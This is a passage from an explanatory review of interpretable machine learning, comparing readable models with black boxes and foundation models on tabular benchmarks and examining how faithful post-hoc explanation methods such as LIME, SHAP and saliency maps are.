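A large set of good models need not be a varied one, either. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks in groups of 100, changing one source of randomness at a time. Different starting weights often led to fewer good networks that disagreed more with each other. Shuffling the order of the training data tended to give more good networks, but their predictions were more alike. The step from "many good models" to "some simple ones" needs variety, which a count alone doesn't establish. (All the networks in a group had the same architecture, so none was simpler than the rest.)

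### Noisy and noise-free problems

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, in which the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. Whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on finding a job next year, which isn't in any current record. By contrast, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin thinks this difference explains why deep networks transformed work on images and language but have helped little with many noisy problems, and that machine learning researchers long failed to see how large it is.

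The table sorts some examples from this and earlier sections.

| Prediction | Do the inputs settle the outcome? | What works |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest, from age and criminal record | No | Short rule lists do about as well as black boxes |
| Loan default, from credit history | No | Additive models and small trees do about as well |
| Tomorrow's ozone level, from weather readings | No | Large linear regressions gave too many false alarms |
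| Whether a compound contains chlorine, from its mass spectrum | Nearly | A decision tree was 95% accurate |
| The object in a photograph | Yes | Deep networks lead clearly |
| A handwritten digit, from its image | Yes | Almost every method does well |
| A planet's period, from its distance | Yes | A one-line formula |

Noise-free problems can have simple solutions too, but for other reasons. Kepler's law is simple because the law of gravity is simple. Rudin and colleagues say the classes of handwritten digits are so far apart that almost any boundary between them works. But when a complicated function determines the outcome exactly, the Rashomon set is tiny, and the argument gives no reason to expect a simple model.

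Many of the detailed simulations that models are trained to imitate in computational science contain no randomness. A black box that someone tries to explain with a simpler model also always gives the same output for the same input. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity when people explain a finished model, even where there is none in predicting the real outcomes. For example, a bank might find a short decision tree that predicts defaults as well as its neural network does, but be unable to find one that reproduces the network's decisions.

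The sorting also depends on what researchers have measured. Breiman describes noise as the effect of unmeasured variables. In the 1970s, he worked on a project that tried to forecast ozone in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, and it failed. Better measurements of the upper air might make the problem less noisy, and a complex model might then help more. Likewise, the data on ground that slides in earthquakes left out soil type, so some of the apparent chance in them was probably missing information. Rudin's argument can therefore stop applying to a field when its researchers get better instruments.

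A high error rate doesn't prove that a problem is noisy. In one of Breiman's comparisons, which involved sorting 214 glass samples into six types, the random forest got 22.0% wrong and the single tree 30.4%. Each piece of glass has a definite type, so many of the mistakes may reflect the small number of samples. On a diabetes dataset, the forest's error was similar, at 24.2%, but the tree's was only 25.3%. Rudin's division would explain the smaller gap if chance plays a larger part in the diabetes data, but the forest's error rate alone couldn't distinguish the two cases.

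### Settling the question for one dataset

Semenova, Rudin and their colleagues recommend starting with several very different algorithms, such as a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network. If they all perform about equally well on held-out data, a simple model is worth looking for. If the complex ones perform clearly better, the simple classes tried so far are probably too limited. This test is easy to run, but it can mislead because the algorithms may all have missed the same pattern.

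The next step is to run a modern search for the best interpretable model. If it finds one that matches the black box on new data, an accurate simple model exists for that problem, and no theorem or noise measurement is needed to show it. The match should be closer than the five-point margin in the experiments, and the people affected by the model's mistakes should help decide how close.

Showing that no accurate simple model exists takes more evidence than showing that one does. Suppose an exact search proves that every decision tree with at most ten leaves misclassifies at least 18% of 10,000 training cases, while a neural network misclassifies only 12% of new cases. Chance would typically shift these error rates by less than half a percentage point, and the best tree would probably do worse on new data than in training. No tree of that size can then match the network. If the search runs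 out of time before proving the 18% bound, a tree that matches the network might still exist.

Cases with identical inputs but different outcomes provide another check, because they set a minimum error for every model that uses the same variables, black boxes included. If a short rule list already comes close to that minimum, a more complex model can barely improve on it. The check works best when each variable has only a few possible values, since few cases match exactly on precise measurements.

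Repeating the comparison with more data also helps. If the black box's advantage in accuracy grows with the training set, the simple model probably came close before only because there were too few data to reveal a more complicated pattern.

Even an exhaustive search covers only the variables it is given. Breiman's chlorine project had mass spectra for 30,000 compounds, and the spectra varied so much in length that standard methods were hard to apply. Breiman studied the marks that chlorine leaves in a spectrum and turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions, which the algorithm used to build a tree. A search that used only the raw spectra might have found no good tree.

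## How much accuracy transparent models lose

An exhaustive search can show whether a simple model matches a black box on one dataset, but someone choosing a method for a hospital or a bank also wants to know how much accuracy a readable model usually loses. Several large comparisons from 2025 and 2026 help to estimate this loss, which depends heavily on which readable model is compared with which black box.

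### Tabular foundation models

For many years the strongest black boxes on tabular data were boosted decision trees, which the user has to train and tune separately for each dataset. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its makers train only once, usually on artificial tables. To make such a table, a program draws a random web of causes, in which each quantity is a noisy function of some of the others, and then picks some quantities as inputs and one as the outcome. A hospital that wants to use the finished network gives it the records of past patients, with their outcomes, and the record of a new patient. The network returns a prediction without any further training. It approximates

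p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ,

where D is the past records, x* the new patient, y* the outcome, and φ a process that could have produced the records. In effect, the network averages over many possible processes and gives more weight to those that fit the records.

The first of these models to attract wide attention, TabPFN, appeared in 2023 and could handle about 1,000 rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the latest major version in May 2026, which can handle a million. These models are even harder to interpret than boosted trees. A hospital that uses one has no model fitted to its own patients that it could inspect, because each prediction comes from a general-purpose network, with tens of millions of parameters, that processes all the hospital's past records at once.

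### TabArena

The most careful public comparison is *TabArena*, which its maintainers update as new models appear. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) chose 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks. They excluded duplicates, datasets with fewer than 500 training rows, data generated by a formula, and tables made from images. They then ran 16 kinds of model with default settings and, for most of them, 200 random variations of those settings. An entry marked "tuned and ensembled" combines the predictions of several variations.

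TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. The chance that model A beats model B on a dataset is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. The scale needs a fixed point, so TabArena gives a random forest with default settings a rating of 1,000.

In the 2025 results, tuned and ensembled explainable boosting machines (EBMs) had a rating of 1,292, and LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, had 1,532. With a 240-point lead, LightGBM should beat the EBMs on about four datasets in five. Linear models rated below 970, lower than even the untuned random forest.

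By late 2026 foundation models held the top places on the leaderboard. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Seldon, came fourth of 109 entries on the official leaderboard of 16 November, with 1,904 points. LimiX-2 was 94 points ahead of it, and NVIDIA's Kumo-Tabular was 67 ahead. All three ran with default settings. Results are similar on TALENT, a collection of about 300 datasets. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 had the best average rank across 274 of them.

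### From wins to errors

Elo ratings and average ranks reflect how often a model beats others, but not by how much. If one model beats another by a thousandth of a point on all 51 datasets, its Elo rating will be far higher, even though the difference is too small for a doctor or banker to notice.

Ratings from different leaderboards aren't comparable either. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, sets a default XGBoost model at 1,000 points, while TabArena sets a random forest at 1,000. Tuned and ensembled LightGBM has 1,150 points on BeyondArena and 1,410 on TabArena, but the lower rating doesn't mean it did worse.

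TabArena also reports a measure called improvability, which does depend on the margin. For one dataset it is

(error of this model − error of the best model) / error of this model.

If a model's error is 0.20 and the best model's is 0.15, the improvability is 25%. The table uses averages over the 51 datasets from October 2026, which *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full. The last column converts each average into an error on a scale where the best model's error is 100. All the models except Kumo-Tabular are tuned and ensembled.

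| Model | Elo | Improvability | Approximate error (best = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4% | 105 |
| LightGBM | 1,410 | 17.1% | 121 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 126 |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% | 129 |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 151 |

The EBM's error is about 4% higher than LightGBM's and about 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. These percentages come from a rough conversion that treats an average over many datasets as if it came from one. With the 2025 figures, the same conversion gives the EBM an error about 7% higher than LightGBM's.

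On the 38 datasets that involve predicting a category, the EBM's error is only 3.5% above LightGBM's. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena defines the error as 1 minus the AUC. So if LightGBM had an AUC of 0.850 on a typical dataset, the EBM would have about 0.845, a linear model 0.822 and Kumo-Tabular 0.872. On the 13 datasets that involve predicting a quantity, the EBM's error is about 7% above LightGBM's and the linear model's is about 46% above.

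A good additive model loses very little accuracy compared with boosted trees on most yes-or-no problems. This supports Rudin's claim as it stood in 2018, when boosted trees were the main competition. The EBM even beats the random forest, which was Breiman's example of a model that is accurate but hard to read. But the gap to the best foundation models is several times larger than the gap to boosted trees, and it opened within about two years.

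### Loan defaults, tested again

In credit scoring, Rudin's team entered a readable model in the FICO contest and found no loss of accuracy. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of 1,000 to about 532,000 borrowers each. Here are the average AUCs of some of the methods.

| Method | AUC | Lead over logistic regression |
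|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7147 | – |
| XGBoost | 0.7253 | 0.0106 |
| Random forest | 0.7385 | 0.0238 |
| LightGBM | 0.7472 | 0.0325 |
| CatBoost | 0.7496 | 0.0349 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.7644 | 0.0497 |

Given 100 pairs of borrowers, each with one who defaulted and one who didn't, logistic regression rates the defaulter as riskier in about 71 pairs and TabPFN-3 in about 76. TabPFN-3 did better on all 14 datasets. The gap also depends on which black box is used. It was one pair in 100 with XGBoost and three or four with CatBoost, another program for boosted trees.

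This is good evidence that plain logistic regression loses some accuracy on credit data. It is much weaker evidence about readable models in general, because none of the 33 methods was a generalised additive model (GAM), which can fit curves that logistic regression can't. Threshold variables partly make up for this limitation. They cut XGBoost's lead over logistic regression from 1.0 percentage points to 0.1 in the FICO results, but Baesens and colleagues did not give logistic regression such variables. They also compressed the variables into mixtures in datasets with more than 99 usable variables, which may have included three of the 14, and a logistic regression on mixtures is hardly readable. Their literature review cites interpretable methods for credit risk, including additive models, that often lose little accuracy.

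Logistic regression was better at predicting how many borrowers would default, which a bank needs to know as well as which ones are riskier. Its predicted default rate was on average within 0.1 percentage points of the true one, while TabPFN-3's was on average 1.42 points too low, and too low on every dataset. For 10,000 loans with the average default rate of 22.1%, TabPFN-3 would predict about 2,070 defaults when 2,210 occur. A bank relying on that prediction would set aside too little money. The error is fairly easy to correct if the bank recalibrates the model in a separate step, as banks often do.

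The accuracy gap also changes with the data. Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters step by step from six of the larger datasets, using default settings for every method.

| Share of borrowers who default | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

When the training data contained very few defaulters, CatBoost lost its lead over logistic regression and fell slightly behind it. TabPFN-3 stayed ahead, but its lead more than halved.

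### Why the studies disagree

Tuning is one reason studies disagree about whether transparent models lose accuracy. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM score almost the same on TabArena, at 1,192 and 1,184 points. Tuning and ensembling add 227 points to LightGBM but only 63 to the EBM. A researcher who compares the two with default settings will therefore find no trade-off, while one who tunes both will find a small one. Both findings are valid, but the first depends on using LightGBM, since CatBoost scores 1,361 points with default settings.

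Ensembling can also make EBMs harder to read. In regression, the average of ten EBMs is still a sum of curves, so one can average the ten curves for age and plot the result. But averaging predicted probabilities produces a model that is no longer exactly additive. A hospital that insists on a readable model might have to use a single EBM and accept a slightly lower score.

A more important reason is the quality of the transparent model used for comparison. On the error scale above, the linear model scores 151, the EBM 126 and LightGBM 121, so the EBM closes about four fifths of the gap between the linear model and LightGBM. Many studies use linear or logistic regression as their only transparent model, and most of the accuracy loss they attribute to transparency comes from assuming linear effects.

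Builders may be able to improve the GAM further by training it on a foundation model's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. A borrower with a 22% risk of default appears in the records as a 0 or a 1, and this randomness makes the GAM's curves harder to estimate. A foundation model might predict 0.20, which is much less noisy but slightly too low. A GAM trained on such predictions would learn the foundation model's bias too, so builders would need to check it against real outcomes. None of the benchmarks in this section tests a GAM trained this way.

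Benchmarks also hold the data fixed. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they did no feature engineering (deriving new variables from existing ones) and that it could change the ranking. If reading a model leads to better data, as Rudin argues, a benchmark leaves out the main advantage of readable models. But better variables would probably help the black box too, so they may not close the accuracy gap.

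The measured accuracy gap also depends on the choice of datasets. Neuralk-AI leaves out of its industrial test suite any dataset on which boosted trees already score close to the maximum. This is a sensible way to tell strong models apart, but it removes cases in which a simple model may have done just as well. Cheng and colleagues' program discards artificial tables whose outcome is too hard to predict, and they warn that their foundation model may therefore do worse on noisy real data. According to the Rashomon argument, simple models should keep up on noisy problems, such as predicting re-arrest. Averages over all kinds of data can't confirm that, and researchers could learn more by grouping the datasets by noise and reporting the gap for each group.

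Many of the people who run these comparisons also build models that compete in them. Neuralk-AI and Prior Labs report on their own products, and several of TabArena's founders disclose that they have worked on models in its rankings. There is no sign that they treated EBMs unfairly. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to try, and Erickson and colleagues let the EBM train past the one-hour limit that applied to other models.

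### Later dates and new places

TabArena splits each dataset into training and test rows at random. A random split can test, for example, how well a model predicts for more patients from the same hospital in the same years, but it gives little evidence of how well the model would predict for patients from later years or other hospitals.

Readable models could do better under such a distribution shift, because an expert can remove a pattern that won't hold in the new data. Testing on a random split would hide this advantage and may even make it look like a loss. In the Christchurch earthquake study, correcting the EBM's curves to agree with soil mechanics reduced its accuracy, but the test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites. The corrected model might do better in the next earthquake, where patterns specific to the Christchurch data no longer help.

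A readable model can still extrapolate poorly. An EBM's curves come from decision trees, so they are flat beyond the range of the training data. If the largest house in that data is 200 square metres, size will contribute the same amount to the prediction for a 300-square-metre house as for a 200-square-metre one. A linear model continues the trend, which may be more or less accurate. The TabPFN-3 paper notes that most tree-based methods can't extrapolate, which is why the model's training included extrapolation tasks.

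In 39 of BeyondArena's 142 datasets, the test rows come from a later period or from groups absent from the training data. Foundation models lead there too, though Seldon drops from second place on the random splits to fourth on the full set. Prior Labs also tested TabPFN-3 on four large datasets that it split by time, and the model beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours.

Linear models come closer to LightGBM on BeyondArena, where their error is about 16% higher, than on TabArena, where it is about 25% higher. Their simplicity may not be the reason, because the datasets are different and most of the splits are still random. More importantly, the 41 entries that Cheng and colleagues list for BeyondArena include no EBMs or other GAMs, so we can't tell from its results whether the best readable models for tabular data hold up better than black boxes when conditions change.

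### Is the trade-off a law?

There is a sense in which the trade-off is a mathematical certainty. Let A be the set of all models and B the readable ones among them. Since every model in B is also in A,

lowest true error in A ≤ lowest true error in B.

No improvement in method can reverse this. But the inequality allows the two sides to be equal, and it concerns the best models that exist, which are not necessarily the ones that training finds. The error of a trained model has three parts:

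error = noise + error from the restricted form + error from limited data.

Restricting a model's form can only raise its approximation error, but it often lowers its estimation error because the model has fewer ways to overfit. In an example with invented figures, suppose noise accounts for 20 percentage points of every model's error.

| Training rows | Model | Restricted form | Limited data | Total error |
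|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Readable | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22.0% |
| 1,000 | Black box | 0 | 3.0 | 23.0% |
| 100,000 | Readable | 1.0 | 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 100,000 | Black box | 0 | 0.3 | 20.3% |

On the same problem, the readable model is more accurate with 1,000 rows and less accurate with 100,000. So the inequality always holds, but the gap that a researcher measures also depends on the amount of data and the training method. Likewise, in the credit data, logistic regression and CatBoost were nearly tied with 750 borrowers (AUC 0.673 and 0.677), but CatBoost was clearly ahead on the full datasets.

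Foundation models learn during pretraining what tables tend to look like, so they need less data without having to restrict their form. With the same 750 borrowers, TabPFN-3 reached 0.700. Simple models used to have their best chance of winning on small datasets, but they no longer win on small samples of these credit data.

But the inequality doesn't limit this kind of prior knowledge to black boxes. In principle, a network could learn from artificial tables to output the curves of a GAM instead of only a prediction. The second part of the error would remain, and its size would have to be measured for each problem. Crook and colleagues' argument about limited time also applies here. What matters to a developer is the gap that remains when the money runs out, and better software for building readable models can shrink it.

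### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison would include the strongest readable models, such as explainable boosting machines, optimised trees and scoring systems, and would limit their size so that people could read them. Researchers would spend the same number of hours tuning the readable models and the black boxes, and would have the same chance to clean the data and derive new variables for each. An independent team would hold back test cases from a later year or another institution. It would report the difference in errors, with a margin of uncertainty, and check whether predicted rates match observed rates.

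The result should also be in units that matter to the model's users. Ranking five more pairs in every 100 correctly might be worth a great deal to a bank with a million loans, but the same improvement might change hardly any decisions in a hospital that can treat every patient above a low risk threshold.

Parts of this test would take little new work, because Baesens and colleagues have already prepared 14 credit datasets and run 33 methods on them. Adding an EBM to that comparison would show how much of the five-point gap comes from requiring a transparent model and how much from requiring a linear one. Adding an EBM to BeyondArena would separate the same two effects on data from later years and new groups.

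## Whether post-hoc explanations are faithful to the model

A bank that chooses a black box for its extra accuracy still has to tell applicants why it refused them. It can use a post-hoc explanation, but Rudin argues that nobody should trust an explanation that may be false in the case at hand. Researchers have tested how often explanations mislead people, and the results depend on how the explanation method works and what its user wants to know.

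### Fitting a line near one case

LIME, the method that *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, makes many altered copies of a case and runs the black box on each. It then fits a simple linear model g to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. In symbols, it minimises

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + penalty(g),

where f is the black box, z runs over the copies, w(z) is a copy's weight, and the penalty keeps the number of variables in g small. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

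LIME's explanation of a prediction depends on which inputs count as close to the case being explained. Suppose the black box computes x³ − 3x and the case is x = 0. If LIME spreads its altered copies of the case evenly between −1 and 1 and weights them equally, the best-fitting line has a slope of −2.4, so a higher x seems to lower the prediction. If the copies run from −3 to 3, the slope is +2.4. Both lines are correct fits, because a small increase in x lowers the output and a large one raises it. LIME also picks its copies at random, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as one source of uncertainty in its results.

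### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them in SHAP to divide a prediction among a model's inputs. Let v(S) be the prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. Input i then receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

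where n is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This is the average change in the prediction when somebody reveals the inputs one at a time, in random order, and reaches i. Two inputs have only two possible orders, so

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(2)].

Most models can't run with an input missing, so a post-hoc explanation method that leaves one out has to fill in a value. In a made-up example, a bank's model predicts a 30% risk of default for borrowers who have missed a payment and 10% for everyone else. The model's inputs also include whether a debt collector has written to the borrower, but this doesn't affect the prediction. Half of the bank's borrowers have missed a payment. Of these, 90% have had a letter, compared with 10% of the rest. For an applicant who has missed a payment and had a letter, the model predicts a 30% risk.

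| How the method fills in unknown inputs | v(none) | v(payment) | v(letter) | v(both) | Credit to missed payment | Credit to letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one borrower with a clean record | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| From all borrowers at random | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| From borrowers who match the known inputs | 20 | 30 | 28 | 30 | 6 | 4 |

In the bottom row, v(letter) is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28, because most people who get letters have missed a payment. The missed payment therefore gets ½(30 − 20) + ½(30 − 28) = 6 points, and the letter gets ½(28 − 20) + ½(30 − 30) = 4, even though the model never uses the letter. If letters and missed payments were unrelated, the two lower rows would be the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent, which they usually aren't.

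Each row correctly answers a different question. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends drawing from all borrowers for loan applicants, who want to know what would change the decision, and matching the known inputs for scientists, who want to find every variable connected with an outcome. But drawing from all borrowers creates unlikely people, such as someone with a perfect record and a debt in collection. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the explanation then depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Using a fixed comparison is also a problem because tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point (*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 2026).

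Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP by proving that only one way of dividing credit among features has certain desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi reply in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that the proof means little in practice, because the value function v can be defined in several ways that give very different results.

### Following the slope

For images, the simplest method is the gradient. If S(x) is a network's score for "dog", the saliency map shows ∂S/∂xᵢ for each pixel i, which is how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly.

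A slope can mislead once the score has levelled off. Suppose the score rises in step with x until x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3 the slope is zero, even though x produced the whole score. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline x̄ and multiplying by the distance:

IG = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ S′(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα.

From a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the result is 3 × ⅓ = 1, the full rise. The user must again choose a baseline. Two other variants are meant to make the maps clearer. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, while Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network.

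### Maps of a network with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that describes the network should change. They ran this test on a large network for photographs and on smaller ones for handwritten digits and clothing.

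The plain gradient changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers, and so did GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM stayed the same however many layers were randomised. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values soon lost any relation to the original ones, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture.

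In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures. People may therefore find a map convincing only because it outlines the object they expected to see.

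*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a method passes the randomization test depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A photograph with a single object may be a poor test, since there is little else to highlight. Passing is also weak evidence, because a map can depend on the model's weights without describing them correctly. Developers still use the test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image network designed to be interpretable, and the network's maps changed a great deal when its weights were randomized.

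### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The team then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the seven inputs in the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked image patches similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad gave almost uncorrelated rankings of individual pixels (0.001).

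Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the model 2x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10, the gradient is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, gives 2 and 10, so x₂ ranks first. The gradient measures each input's effect per unit, while the product measures its contribution to the total. On the COMPAS data, these two methods consistently disagreed, while the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which measures nearly the same thing.

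People risk treating all these numbers as measures of the same thing. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they choose between conflicting explanations, 86% of the answers either described a rule of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method, or amounted to "I don't know". *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree. That would remove the need to choose, but two methods can both be misleading even when they agree.

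### What the theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, it treats each input as if its curve were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

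For a model with one input and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the attribution at x = 1 to be f(1) − f(0). This is 1 for both f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x². But raising x to 1.1 increases the first model's output to 1.1 and reduces the second's to 0.88. The attribution doesn't show whether raising x would increase or decrease the output, but the gradient at x = 1 does, since it is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

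Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every case, input and behaviour that a user might want to distinguish, as long as the models can be about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. Any rule for inferring the behaviour from a complete and linear attribution then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding it absent, each for the least favourable model. In this sense, no rule beats a coin flip, which scores 0.5 on both. This matters in practice. One study of cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on survival. That doesn't follow, since the function x − x² has an attribution of zero at x = 1 but is falling there as x rises.

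A worst case may be rare, so the team also tested ordinary networks, training ten on each of eight datasets. They measured how well each explanation method predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

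Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To find out whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output, researchers can change those pixels and run the network again. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that two equally good models may rely on correlated inputs, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, in opposite orders. No ranking of the inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete, because a faithful ranking has to follow each model, a stable one has to be the same for both, and a complete one has to put one input above the other. The proof is short, and a computer has checked it. In 68% of 77 public datasets, the team found rankings that changed when they retrained the model with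 a different random seed.

Each of those rankings may be perfectly faithful to its own model, but a bank could tell the same applicant that the main problem was income or that it was debt, depending on the random seed used in training. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models brings such reversals below 1%, though some features are then reported as tied. The averaged explanation also describes all of those models, while the refusal came from only one of them, unless the bank averages their predictions too.

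### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a misleading cue to the training images of one class, either a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved less than 10%.

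When the researchers examined images that contained the tag, the maps highlighted it, but they often did the same for networks that didn't use the tag. No method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

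| What people saw besides the predictions | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The maps and concept scores helped somewhat, since people who saw them without a warning rated the faulty network a point lower than the sound one. But they still gave it a 3, the middle of the scale. People clearly rejected the faulty network only when they had both the concept scores and a warning, and a concept score can reveal a cue only if someone thinks to test for it.

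Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, used a classifier instead of human judges. For each kind of cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple images of shapes, then trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart from their heatmaps. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The heatmaps therefore contain evidence of the fault that people often can't see. This method can't yet find unknown faults, because the classifier learned from networks with the same cue as those in the test.

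These experiments also assume an honest builder, whereas somebody can build a model so that its explanations hide what it uses.

### Where explanations have worked

Post-hoc explanations have nevertheless exposed real faults. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that heatmaps had revealed an accidental fault in an image classifier, which recognised horses partly by a source tag printed on many of the horse photographs. In a better-known case, LIME showed that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, though LIME's developers had deliberately trained the network to do this. They also found that non-experts could use LIME to choose the better of two text classifiers, and to improve a poor one by deciding which words it should ignore.

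For some models, attributions are exact. If a model is a sum of curves, completeness and linearity together force the credit for input i to be

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ.

In an explainable boosting machine, whose curves all average zero, the credit from each single-variable curve is its height. The explanation is faithful but hardly necessary, because anyone can plot the curve. For ensembles of decision trees, which are much harder to read, the TreeSHAP algorithm calculates exact Shapley values, without sampling error. But the user must still choose how to fill in missing inputs, and an exact Shapley value doesn't show what would happen if an input rose.

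A more recent approach changes the model so that the explanation has something to measure. Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when somebody alters an input, and if training has prepared the model for that alteration. Steerling-8B learned from text with many words masked, so a missing word is a normal input for it. The effect of a word on the output is then

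αᵢ = score with the word − score with the word masked.

Masking a word avoids inventing a replacement for it, but works only for models trained with masking. It also tests one word at a time, so if either of two words is enough to produce the output, masking each in turn shows no effect.

Some researchers examine a network's internal units instead of its inputs. This is also post-hoc if nobody designed those units to be readable. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a concept, such as "plural noun", from the network's internal state. A sparse autoencoder breaks that state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Madsen and colleagues, who sell a rival kind of model, collect the evidence against both. A probe can detect a concept that the network never uses, and probes have recovered concepts accurately from randomised representations. Sparse autoencoders trained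 from different random seeds find different features, and in one 2026 comparison random versions matched trained ones on some standard tests. Researchers therefore now give more weight to comparisons with random baselines and to interventions, in which they change a unit and check whether the output changes as predicted. The sparse OpenAI models discussed earlier did well by this standard, since the description of one circuit correctly predicted that the model would fail on long lists.

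### Looking for faults and certifying a model

Explanations are more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. Suppose that 10 of every 100 networks have a serious hidden fault, and that an explanation method reveals 7 of them but also raises a false alarm for 18 of the 90 networks without one. Of the 25 networks that set off an alarm, 7 (28%) are faulty, so each is well worth investigating. Engineers can do this by removing the suspicious tag from some images and checking whether the predictions change. Of the 75 networks that pass, 3 (4%) are still faulty. To reduce that to 1 in 1,000, the method would have to reveal more than 99% of faults, and no result in the experiments on unknown cues is close to that rate.

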